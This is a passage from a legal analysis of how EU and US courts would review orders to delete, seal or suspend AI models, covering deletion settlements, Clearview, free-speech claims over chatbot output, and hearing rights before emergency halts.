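The provider could instead encrypt one copy, store it offline and delete the others. It could split the key into, say, five parts, any three of which would open the file. The provider, the Commission, a court and two independent laboratories could each hold one part, so that none could run the model alone. Even a very large model fits on a few hard drives, so storing it would cost almost nothing compared with training it again.

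Sealing has the same weakness as deletion, because nobody can prove that the provider has no other copy. Sealing also adds the risk that someone steals the sealed file and enough parts of the key to open it. A government might also press the key holders to unseal a model that is good at cyberattacks so it can use the model itself. The Commission could cite these risks in arguing for deletion, but it would have to show that they were real and that better security could not deal with them.

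In most cases, then, a court would find deletion unnecessary because the model could be sealed instead, so it would not need to balance the harms. Article 93 of the AI Act mentions neither sealing nor deletion, so the simplest legal route may be for the provider to offer sealing during the structured dialogue and for the Commission to make the offer binding.

### The American settlements

The best-known deletion orders offer little evidence of how a court would weigh these harms, because the companies agreed to them. Everalbum used photos from its app, Ever, to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses under another name, according to the JOLT Digest. The app had closed before the settlement. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*.

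The law firm Perkins Coie points out that the Federal Trade Commission's complaint described the improper training but made no legal claim based on it. In a contested case, Everalbum could have argued that the agency was punishing the company for conduct it had not been charged with. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the agency agreed to publish the company's compliance report, which gave outsiders some means of checking its compliance.

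In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. The company paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. Rite Aid settled a case in December 2023 over cameras that had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. It also had to tell other companies to delete the images and anything they had built from them, so the agency had evidently considered that copies might survive elsewhere.

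Rite Aid's settlement comes closest to an order against a dangerous product, since the system had led staff to follow and accuse innocent people. But none of these companies was giving up a general-purpose model that millions of people used. They may have settled because fighting a lawsuit would have cost more than the algorithms were worth.

### The Clearview rulings

Clearview AI has fought its deletion orders in court. The American company copies photographs of faces from websites, turns each face into a set of measurements and lets police forces search the collection. In December 2021 British Columbia's privacy commissioner prohibited it from offering this service in the province. The commissioner also ordered it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting the faces of people there without their consent and to delete those it had.

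Clearview argued that the order was unnecessary, unenforceable and overbroad. A judge rejected these arguments in December 2024, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed the company's appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). Clearview had already left the Canadian market, but the court saw this as a temporary step in response to the investigation. An AI provider that voluntarily switches off its model may likewise face an order to keep it off.

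The court also accepted the "best efforts" wording, which Clearview had called too vague. In an Illinois lawsuit, the company had agreed to stop acquiring residents' faces and to block searches for them. It told the commissioner that it couldn't do the same in British Columbia but never explained why. The court found it reasonable to require Clearview to work out with the commissioner what it could do.

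A judge in Alberta upheld a similar order in May 2025, even though he found that part of the province's privacy rules violated freedom of expression. He wrote that the finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for using the data "stands on its own" (MLex, *Clearview AI loses challenge to Alberta's privacy regulatory regime*, 2025). Clearview said it could not tell which faces came from Alberta. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, the judge considered that the company had created this problem itself and gave it 50 days to report on its compliance.

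That reasoning could hurt AI providers. Training spreads what a model learns from each document across billions of weights, so a provider often cannot remove one person's data cleanly. If a court regards this as the provider's fault, it may be more willing to accept deletion of the whole model.

Still, these rulings concern photographs and measurements of faces, not a model's weights. Clearview could obey both orders and keep its software, as well as its data on people outside the two provinces. The judges reviewed whether the orders were reasonable and did not balance competing interests as a separate step. The Canadian investigators had considered whether Clearview's data collection was proportionate, but not whether the order that stopped it was.

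Both disputes appear to be ongoing. OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021) page lists an appeal hearing for 9 October 2026, and Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling. Neither court seems to have ruled by early December.

Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues a deletion order in Britain could end its business. A court would weigh this kind of harm. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the Court of Appeal hearing in October was about whether British data protection law covers the company's work for foreign clients at all. The judges may therefore never reach the question of harm.

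### Unlawful data and dangerous abilities

Deleting a model because it was trained on unlawful data needs a different justification from deleting one because it is dangerous. A company that had no right to use its training data has a weak claim to keep the model, even if its whole business depends on it. The provider of a dangerous model may not have broken any rule, so a court should count its losses in full.

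Sealing is also a less complete remedy for unlawful data than for a dangerous model. Attackers can't use a dangerous model while it is sealed, but a sealed model that has memorised someone's address may still break the law, because the General Data Protection Regulation counts storing personal data as processing it. The regulation does allow a company to keep data it needs for legal claims, which could justify sealing the model while a case is pending.

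Opinion 28/2024 leaves a company several ways to avoid deleting a model trained on unlawfully processed data. The company can retrain the model, or it can let people report personal details the model has memorised and then try to make the model "unlearn" them, which the EDPB lists among possible safeguards. If the company anonymises the model so that nobody can extract personal data from it, the unlawful training need not make later use of the model unlawful. Authorities can still act against the original training (EDPB slides, 2025).

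None of this helps when a model is dangerous because of what it can do. A fully anonymous model can still write attack code, and a model retrained on lawful data may write it just as well.

In the invented case, a deletion order would almost certainly fail because the fault lies in the safeguards, the provider can fix it in ten days, and 40 million people would permanently lose the model. Even if the bypass helped people make a deadly virus, sealing the weights would probably be enough. The Commission would have a stronger case for deletion if thieves had repeatedly broken into the provider's servers and nobody could store the weights safely. But the thieves might already have a copy, which an order to the provider couldn't destroy.

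## Orders that also restrict speech and access to information

People use AI models to translate foreign news, draft speeches and ask about medicine or politics. An order that halts or withdraws a model therefore limits what they can read and write, as well as what the provider can sell. If a court treats those uses as protected expression, it will usually demand stronger reasons for the order than for one that restricts only business.

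US courts review laws that burden speech much more strictly than laws that restrict only business, which normally need only a rational basis. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) sets out two levels of review for laws that burden speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, a content-neutral law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, judges presume that a law aimed at particular content is unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

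A free speech claim would be especially useful against an order like the one issued in June 2026, because ECRA, the export control act, shields the government's evidence from ordinary review but not from constitutional claims.

In the EU, Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. It lacks the qualified wording that weakens the freedom to conduct a business. It has the same meaning as Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so EU judges follow the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. No EU court appears to have decided whether a model's answers are expression.

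### Whose expression it would be

A model has no free speech rights, so a challenger would have to rely on the rights of the provider, people who write with the model, or people who read its answers.

The provider can argue that it speaks through the rules it gives the model, such as rules on whether to take sides on abortion or which jokes to refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court (2024) treated similar choices by social media companies as speech. Texas had barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts based on viewpoint. The Court reasoned that Facebook and YouTube create an expressive product when they apply their content rules to their main feeds, much as a newspaper editor does by choosing what to print. It sent the case back to the lower courts without a final ruling on the whole law.

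The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect, because a provider doesn't know what its model will say to a particular user. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether any human has chosen to exclude a message if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what is hateful. The majority did not address feeds that simply give users what they seem to want. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* considers this most of what social media algorithms do. A chatbot's answer looks rather like such a feed when the user's prompt mainly shapes it. The provider therefore has a better claim that the rules it wrote are its own speech than that any one answer is.

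A user who writes with the model could argue that the order takes away a tool of speech. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so a burden on a tool of speech can be a burden on speech. But that tax singled out the press, whereas an order meant to prevent cyberattacks would affect writers only incidentally. Writers could also switch to another model or work without one.

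A court considered users' right to receive a chatbot's output in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot, and his mother sued the company behind it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case on 21 May 2025. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

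AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling a mistake. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, thinks Conway should have started with readers' rights, which exist whether or not the speaker has any. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Americans who wanted to read it had rights under the US Constitution, even though the foreign governments that sent it may have had none.

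This argument could protect too much, since any rule about a product that produces words would then restrict what somebody can read. Dobson Santiago would limit it by separating the ideas a chatbot expresses from the way the company designed it, so that a parent could still sue over missing age checks. He admits that the line is hard to draw. If a company designs a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the design defect is what the chatbot says.

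Courts have not settled the point since. *Garcia* ended in a settlement in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, also from May 2025, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's claim over a ChatGPT answer that falsely called him an embezzler. She applied the usual free speech limits on defamation suits without deciding whether the answer was speech. About a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over harm to users, which a California court grouped in February 2026, may clarify the point.

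Readers probably have the strongest of the three claims, because theirs doesn't depend on finding a human author for each answer. Their claim would also help a foreign provider in the United States, since American readers keep their rights even if the company has none.

### The European ban on RT France

The closest EU precedent is a ban on Russian broadcasters. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council of the European Union banned the distribution of several media outlets under Russian state control by satellite, cable or internet. One was RT France, a French channel whose Moscow parent company gets almost all its funding from the Russian state. The channel sued, and in July the General Court of the European Union rejected all its claims in *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022), including a complaint that the Council had not heard it before imposing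 the ban.

The judges applied the four conditions of Article 52(1) of the Charter. They found that the ban respected the essence of free expression because it was temporary and reversible. It ran until 31 July 2022, and the Council could extend it only by a new decision and only while both the war and the propaganda continued. RT France could still do research and interviews in the EU and sell programmes outside it. A time-limited suspension of an AI model would be similar in these respects, since the provider could keep developing the model and serving customers elsewhere.

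The judges did more than check the evidence for obvious errors. They required "sufficiently specific and concrete evidence" and reviewed the channel's broadcasts from 24 to 27 February, in which guests repeatedly called the invasion defensive and the presenters rarely objected. They took this standard from earlier sanctions cases, so an AI provider could not be sure that a court would apply it. Once the judges had accepted the facts, they gave the Council broad discretion in judging whether a ban would work.

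They also rejected every milder measure, on the grounds that a warning banner would have had little effect and that banning only certain content was practically impossible on a rolling news channel. The second reason is much weaker for a hosted model, because the provider can check an answer before the user sees it, as Anthropic's classifiers already do.

The court dealt briefly with the freedom to conduct a business, applying the same four conditions and, on proportionality, mostly referring back to its analysis of freedom of expression. RT France claimed that the ban would soon put it into liquidation, but it gave no evidence of an imminent risk, and the judges noted that the Russian state funded its parent company. An AI provider that makes a similar claim should support it with financial records. If an order against a model survives review under Article 11, a separate claim under Article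 16 is therefore unlikely to defeat it.

Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *Case Law, EU*, raise "serious questions" about the reasoning and call the judgment arguably a deeply problematic application of European law. Later events also suggest that the court was too confident that the ban would be temporary. The Council has renewed it repeatedly, and RT France announced its closure in January 2023, after the French authorities froze its accounts under later sanctions. A provider can therefore expect judges to give more weight to an order's stated end date than to the chance of renewal.

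RT France also relied on the public's right to receive information. The court answered that if the Council could stop broadcasts supporting a war of aggression, it could certainly limit the public's right to watch them. Three Dutch internet providers later made the argument on behalf of their customers, and the General Court gave the same answer in March 2025, according to FRA's *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025).

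That reasoning suits a ban on material that the authority has good reason to suppress. It doesn't apply well to suspending a general-purpose model, because most of what the suspension stops is harmless. For example, the Commission doesn't want to stop a pensioner from getting help with a tax form. Her right to an answer has to be considered separately, and the Strasbourg court has dealt with a similar problem.

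### Lawful websites caught by a block

Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student in Istanbul, kept a website about his academic work on Google Sites, a hosting service. In June 2009 a Turkish criminal court ordered the blocking of another site hosted there, which prosecutors said insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The telecommunications authority said it could block that site only by blocking all of Google Sites. Yıldırım asked the Turkish court to restore access to his own site, but the court refused, and he still could not reach the site in April 2012, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Ahmet Yildirim v. Turkey*.

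In December 2012 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 10 and awarded Yildirim €7,500. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Yildirim v. Turkey* explains that the Convention allows authorities to block material in advance, but requires a particularly strict legal framework and careful review by a court. Turkish law did not authorise blocking an entire domain. UK Human Rights Blog's *Turkish block on Google site breached Article 10 rights, rules Strasbourg* (2013) notes that there was also no evidence that anyone had told Google Sites it was hosting illegal content. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that the Turkish court never considered whether blocking the whole domain was necessary and proportionate.

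The Strasbourg court later extended this protection to ordinary users. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), it allowed three law lecturers to challenge a block on YouTube, even though the order was not directed at them, because the site was an important way for them to receive and share information.

In the invented case, if the Commission suspended the whole model because of one bypass, it would be in a somewhat similar position to the Turkish court. It could not defend itself just by saying nothing narrower was technically possible. It would also have to warn the provider where there was time, and weigh what lawful users would lose. Its legal basis is better than Turkey's if it relies on Article 93 of the AI Act, which expressly mentions withdrawing a model. If it relies only on Article 5(3) of the July regulation, the provider can cite *Yıldırım* to support its argument that no law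 authorised the order.

The interference is also milder in one respect, because a user who loses a model can often get a similar answer from another, whereas Yıldırım lost access to work he had already published. Another model would not replace the conversations and documents users had saved in the suspended service, so the Commission should let them download those files.

### The American ruling on TikTok

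The US Supreme Court was more willing to accept a restriction on a whole service. A 2024 law barred companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States starting 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. The Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

In TikTok v. Garland, the majority of the US Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sotomayor thought this was beyond doubt. The majority held that the law was content-neutral because its purpose was to stop China collecting data about 170 million American users, whatever they posted. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government need not choose the least restrictive measure. TikTok had proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement, but the Court said Congress had latitude to prefer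 something stronger. An EU court would have had to consider whether any of these measures would have worked as well.

The ruling gives limited support to an emergency order against an AI model. The Court deferred to predictions made by Congress. Congress had acted after years of negotiations between the government and TikTok, and it gave the company 270 days. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, by contrast, gave Anthropic no time and no reasons. The Court also said that a law targeting any other speaker would need separate consideration. Justice Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about calling the law neutral, but he voted to uphold it partly because officials had spent so long exploring alternatives.

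### What a model says and what it enables

An authority can object to the ideas in a model's answers or to the acts that the answers make possible. In principle, the second objection is easier to defend. The Commission objects to an attack program because it is dangerous when somebody runs it, whatever opinions it expresses.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, but US export rules required a licence. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court still applied intermediate scrutiny because code also makes a computer perform tasks. A court could treat exploit code written by an AI model the same way.

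But the government can't always get lighter review by pointing to what speech enables. In *TikTok*, the US Supreme Court distinguished the law before it from laws that regulate speech by its function or purpose, citing a ban on material support for terrorists as an example. In 2010, the Court had reviewed that ban more strictly as applied to people who wanted to teach such groups peaceful methods, but still upheld it.

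The Court also thought it significant that TikTok could not escape the law by changing its speech. But Anthropic got the controls on Fable 5 lifted by installing a classifier that makes the model refuse more requests, which changed what the model says. On this point the June order looks less neutral than the TikTok law, even though nobody in the government is known to have objected to the model's opinions.

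### The limit on emergency economic powers

IEEPA, the sanctions law, exempts "informational materials," including books, films and photographs, from control. The exemption dates from a 1988 provision known as the Berman Amendment, and it also bars the president from restricting these materials indirectly.

President Trump tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA in 2020, but federal courts blocked the ban before it took effect, finding that it exceeded this limit on the Act's powers. The government does not dispute that the limit exists. In a 2025 case about sanctions on a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, it argued that the president's order "cannot" prohibit sending informational materials, according to a brief by the ACLU (2025), the civil liberties group that opposed the order.

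Legion's claim that this exemption covers Fable 5 and its answers is arguable, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order. An answer is more like a letter or an article than a machine part. But the essay says the exception in the Treasury's sanctions rules is for pre-existing materials, and a model's answer does not exist until the user asks for it. TikTok's videos fit that description better, as would the published weights of an open-weight model.

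The claim would matter more if a later administration tried to cut off a model through sanctions, since ECRA contains no such limit.

### Two orders compared

If the bypass in the invented case gets the model to write working exploit code, the ten-day suspension would probably survive even a successful speech claim, provided the Commission could show that no temporary filter was ready. A court that accepted the claim would add 40 million users' loss of access to the model's answers to the harm it weighs, and would look harder at whether a filter could have prevented that loss. An open-ended suspension would be harder to defend than it would be without the speech claim, because the judges in *RT France* relied heavily on an end date, and the French court that ruled on the TikTok block in New Caledonia objected to the lack of one.

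An American order against the same model would probably face intermediate scrutiny. Preventing cyberattacks is clearly an important interest. The government would have more trouble defending the order's breadth if, as in June, it cut off every foreigner for every purpose, because a French student in Boston who uses the model to translate a poem poses no risk of a cyberattack. Foreigners in the country generally have free speech rights, although those abroad do not. Americans who lost access as a side effect could also object. A challenge on this ground would have a real chance of succeeding, and a much better one than a claim that the order exceeded ECRA.

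Now suppose the authority objects to a model's political bias. Testers find that the model praises one party's policies in 70% of its answers and a rival party's in 40%, and the authority orders it off the market until the figures match.

In Europe, an order withdrawing a biased model would very probably fail unless the Commission could prove something much closer to the facts of *RT France*, such as a hostile government secretly training the model to justify an invasion. The Commission might cite that judgment to argue that a biased model used by millions threatens democratic debate. But the judgment concerned propaganda for an ongoing war, broadcast by a channel under the aggressor's control, and the court stressed that an international treaty requires states to prohibit such propaganda. Partisan opinion is lawful, and Article 10 protects even ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Publishing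 the test results would also let users judge the model's answers for themselves.

In the United States the order would almost certainly fail. The Supreme Court held in *Moody* that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". The government could answer that the slant emerged by accident from the training data, so the order did not override any editorial decision by the provider. That might weaken the provider's claim, but readers could still object that officials were choosing which political views they may see.

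An authority that disliked a model's politics would be more likely to cite cybersecurity than politics as its reason. In *TikTok*, the government defended the law as a way to stop China from collecting users' data and from secretly manipulating what they see. The Court upheld the law because the record showed that Congress would have passed it over data collection alone. A judge could similarly ask whether officials would have issued an order against a model without the political motive. If they had complained for months about its answers on immigration and then suspended it over a bypass that also worked on rival models, they would struggle to show that they would have. The company could also sue for retaliation if officials were punishing it for its own public statements.

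## Acting without a prior hearing or full reasons

An order can be justified on the facts and still fail because of how the authority made it. European and American law both normally require an authority, before it acts, to tell a company what it plans to do and why, and to let the company reply. In an emergency the authority may act first, but it has to hear the company soon afterwards.

The provider's reply can make a difference when the product is an AI model, because the provider may know that the testers used last month's version or that it can block the bypass by the evening.

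### What EU law requires

Article 41 of the Charter gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. It also gives them access to their file, subject to confidentiality, and requires the institution to give reasons for its decision. The Court of Justice has held that the right to be heard applies even if the law behind the decision does not mention it.

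Article 94 of the AI Act applies Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation to providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 18(3), an authority must give a company at least 10 working days to comment before it takes a measure. It may skip this step if the measure is too urgent to allow it, on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

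The urgency exception lets the Commission postpone only the hearing. Article 18 also requires an authority to state the exact grounds for every measure and tell the company how to challenge it, with no exception for urgency. EU courts accept shorter reasons from an authority that had to act quickly, especially if the company already knew the background. But the authority must give its reasons with the decision and generally cannot supply them for the first time in court.

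### 21 days before a fine, none before a halt

The July regulation gives providers much more procedural protection against fines than against emergency halts. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft had allowed only 14 days, and the trade association CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or two months in complex cases. The provider also gets the documents mentioned in the findings, and a few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file.

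Article 5(3), which grants the emergency power, mentions neither a hearing nor access to documents. Under the European Commission's regulation, access to the file begins only after the preliminary findings, but an interim measure comes before proceedings have opened. A provider facing a small fine therefore has more procedural rights under the regulation than one about to lose its European market.

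Article 94 of the Act should fill most of this gap. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to write the rights in Article 18(3) into the regulation, but the Act already gives them to providers of models. The Commission could hardly reply that Article 94 doesn't cover interim measures because they aren't taken under the Act, since it would then have no power to order them. Article 5(3) describes urgency in nearly the same words as the exception in Article 18(3). The drafters seem to have borrowed the exception without the duty to hear the company afterwards, and a court would probably read that duty into Article 5(3).

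A missing hearing does not always invalidate a decision. In *M.G. and N.R.* (C-383/13 PPU), a 2013 case about two migrants whose detention the Dutch authorities had extended, the Court of Justice held that a judge should annul the decision only if a proper hearing could have led to a different outcome. A provider would have to show that it had something relevant to say, such as an offer to limit security questions to verified customers that same day, but not that this would have changed the Commission's mind.

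In 2022 the General Court held that the Council did not have to hear RT France before banning it, because the invasion of Ukraine made the matter extremely urgent and a delay would have made the ban less effective. The channel put its case to the judges only after the ban had taken effect. The court also thought that an earlier hearing would not have changed the result. That would be harder to conclude about an AI model. Anyone could watch RT France's programmes, but a provider may have good reasons to question how the Commission tested its model.

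The Court of Justice is stricter about decisions that prolong a measure. In *France v People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (C-27/09 P, 2011), it accepted that an authority may freeze an organisation's money without warning, because the organisation could otherwise move it. But before deciding to keep the money frozen, the authority must disclose any new evidence and hear the organisation. By the same reasoning, the Commission might suspend a model for ten days without a hearing, but it would have to hear the provider before extending the suspension.

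### Secret evidence and *Kadi II*

The Commission may have evidence it does not want to show the provider. The leading case on withheld evidence is *Commission v Kadi* (C-584/10 P), known as *Kadi II*. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a United Nations committee listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008 because the authorities had never told him the evidence against him. The Commission then sent him the committee's short summary of reasons, let him comment and kept him on the list. He sued again, and in 2013 the Court ruled in his favour.

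The Court held that an authority must have a sufficiently solid factual basis for its decision. If the person affected disputes the reasons, the authority must substantiate at least one reason sufficient to support the decision. It may have good security grounds for withholding evidence from that person, but the judges can ask to see the evidence and decide whether it needs to stay secret.

The judges ignore secret evidence if they find the secrecy unjustified and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence. If the secrecy is justified, they look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary. They also consider whether the evidence is less convincing because the person could not answer it.

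Most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, but the authorities gave the Court no evidence to support them. One allegation, that he had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists, was too vague to answer because it included no dates and no names of the firms or extremists.

A bypass is unusual as secret evidence because disclosing it to the provider makes the public safer. The provider can start blocking the exact prompts once it has them, whereas a terrorist suspect might escape after learning what the authorities know. The Commission may need to hide the prompts from the public but has little reason to hide them from the provider. Without the prompts, the provider may also have no way to check the Commission's tests, because the Commission can require it to turn off logging while they run.

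Intelligence about attackers is more sensitive. If an intercepted message showed that a criminal group was using the bypass against hospitals, the Commission could tell the provider about the attacks without revealing how it knew. The July regulation also excludes the AI Act scientific panel's internal documents from the file. But *Kadi II* suggests that if the Commission relied on a warning from the panel, it would have to give the provider at least a summary.

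### Seizing first and hearing later in the United States

The US Constitution bars federal and state authorities from taking anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law", which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long made an exception for urgent dangers. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. The storage company argued there was time for a hearing, because the poultry would stay in the same condition in cold storage for three months.

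The Court held that the legislature could reasonably decide not to wait for a hearing. But it relied on the owner's right to sue afterwards, when whoever had seized the poultry would have to prove that it was unfit to eat, and the inspectors' opinion would not be conclusive.

In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials seized shipments of Nutrilite, a food supplement, because they thought the booklet sold with it misled customers. They did not claim that the supplement itself was harmful. The Supreme Court allowed the seizures without a prior hearing because each one began a lawsuit in which the company could contest the government's case in full. On that reasoning, an official may decide alone that there is enough evidence to start a case, but the company must get a hearing before the outcome is final.

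The Court's fullest discussion of timing is in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law required inspectors to immediately stop surface mining that created an imminent danger to the public or the environment. The law defined the danger fairly precisely, which reduced the risk of mistakes. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order expired after 30 days unless a hearing was held at or near the mine. The Court found these safeguards sufficient even without a prior hearing.

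In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit said that national security alone does not justify postponing a hearing. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors for self-driving cars, as a "Chinese military company". Judge Garcia wrote in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the government should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it, unless the government could show a "particularized" need to wait. The Pentagon argued that companies given advance notice might hide their ties to China, but it did not explain how Hesai would do so.

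Garcia contrasted this with a 1974 case in which officials seized a yacht without notice because its owner could have sailed it away. That risk is much smaller for a model running on its provider's servers, since the provider gains little by hiding the model and can switch it off whenever the order arrives. But if the provider has the weights ready to publish, a warning might lead it to release them early, and nobody could then recall the copies.

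Two courts have applied these principles in the dispute over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had shown no urgency. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could switch off or alter its models during military operations, but undisputed evidence showed that it could not do this once the models were in use. The judge thought the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if asked.

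The government won a month later in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a parallel designation under another statute. That statute lets the Pentagon delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. The judges found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the decision and the reasons for it, then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

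### What Anthropic learned in June 2026, and when

The June order was in writing. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received a letter, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* incorrectly says that Anthropic received only verbal notice. The mistake may come from Anthropic's complaint that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the bypass.

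It is less clear how much warning Anthropic had. Rozenshtein reports that, according to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration first asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. If so, Anthropic knew about the concern, but not necessarily about the evidence or the coming export order. The California judge drew a similar distinction. Three days before the supply-chain designation, the Pentagon had threatened to impose it if Anthropic did not accept its contract terms, but the company learned the factual basis only during the lawsuit and had no chance to answer it before the designation. The four members of Congress who wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick asked when officials had first raised the problem and whether the company had had a chance to fix it.

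Lutnick's stated reason was that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not say which military uses he feared, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, or give details of the security problem. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, according to Newstimes. Anthropic had to work out for itself which report the order was based on, and it did not know whether the government had other evidence.

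Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, three days after the letter. This was faster than the timetable in *Hodel*, but the department had no deadline for a decision, and no independent official heard both sides.

The export rules also let a company appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, but an appeal does not suspend an order unless the Under Secretary agrees. In June the Under Secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, who would have reviewed a letter signed by his own superior. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reports.

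Anthropic could have raised a due process claim even though ECRA excludes most ordinary judicial review. The government might have answered that the company had no protected interest, since the Supreme Court held in a 1904 case about imported tea that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That answer is incomplete because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

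Customers would have had more difficulty claiming a right to a hearing. A lawyer for Legion, a legal software company that sued over the order, later objected that the government had acted "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane. But Lutnick had addressed the order to Anthropic. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew its approval of their nursing home, because the decision affected them only indirectly.

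An American or EU court might have excused the lack of a hearing on 12 June if officials could show that the danger was real and too urgent to wait for one. The lack of a full explanation is harder to excuse. An EU court would probably have annulled a decision with such general reasons, which resemble the vague allegation about Kadi's Albanian firms. An American court might have accepted such reasons for a few days. But even the ruling in the government's favour on the supply-chain designation relied on the fact that the Pentagon had promptly given its reasons, and Anthropic apparently still had no written account of the evidence when it met officials.

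The government would find it harder next time to justify acting without first hearing from the company. The letter that ended the dispute allows the department to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*. Those commitments are not public. Since the two sides now have a working relationship, a judge following *Hesai* would ask why officials could not call the company before sending another letter.

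### Making an urgent order defensible

In the invented case, the Commission could hear the provider on the same day it acted. In the morning, it could confidentially send the provider the prompts used in the bypass, the model version it had tested, the results and a draft order, and ask for a reply by six in the evening. That is far short of 10 working days, so the Commission would still have to rely on the urgency exception. But the provider could correct an obvious mistake, and the Commission could show the judges that it had limited the hearing no more than the danger required.

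The order itself should explain what the model helped attackers do, why the Commission could not wait, and why it rejected any milder measures the provider offered that day. It should also say exactly what the provider has to show to get the model back online. If some evidence is secret, the Commission can put it in a separate file for the judges and give the provider a summary detailed enough for it to respond.

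A proper hearing should follow within two or three days, preferably before officials who did not prepare the order. The provider could bring its engineers and repeat the tests in front of the officials. The Commission should then confirm, narrow or lift the suspension in a written decision within a week. The suspension would end on the tenth day unless the Commission had heard the provider again and found a reason to extend it.

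The Commission could not hear all 3,000 firms that depend on the model, but it could set up an address where hospitals and other critical users could request an exemption, and answer each request within a day.

The Commission should order a halt without warning the provider in advance only if the warning itself would be dangerous. For example, if it had evidence that the provider planned to publish the model's weights that afternoon, it could order the halt first and hear the provider that evening.

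## Review under British, German and American constitutional law

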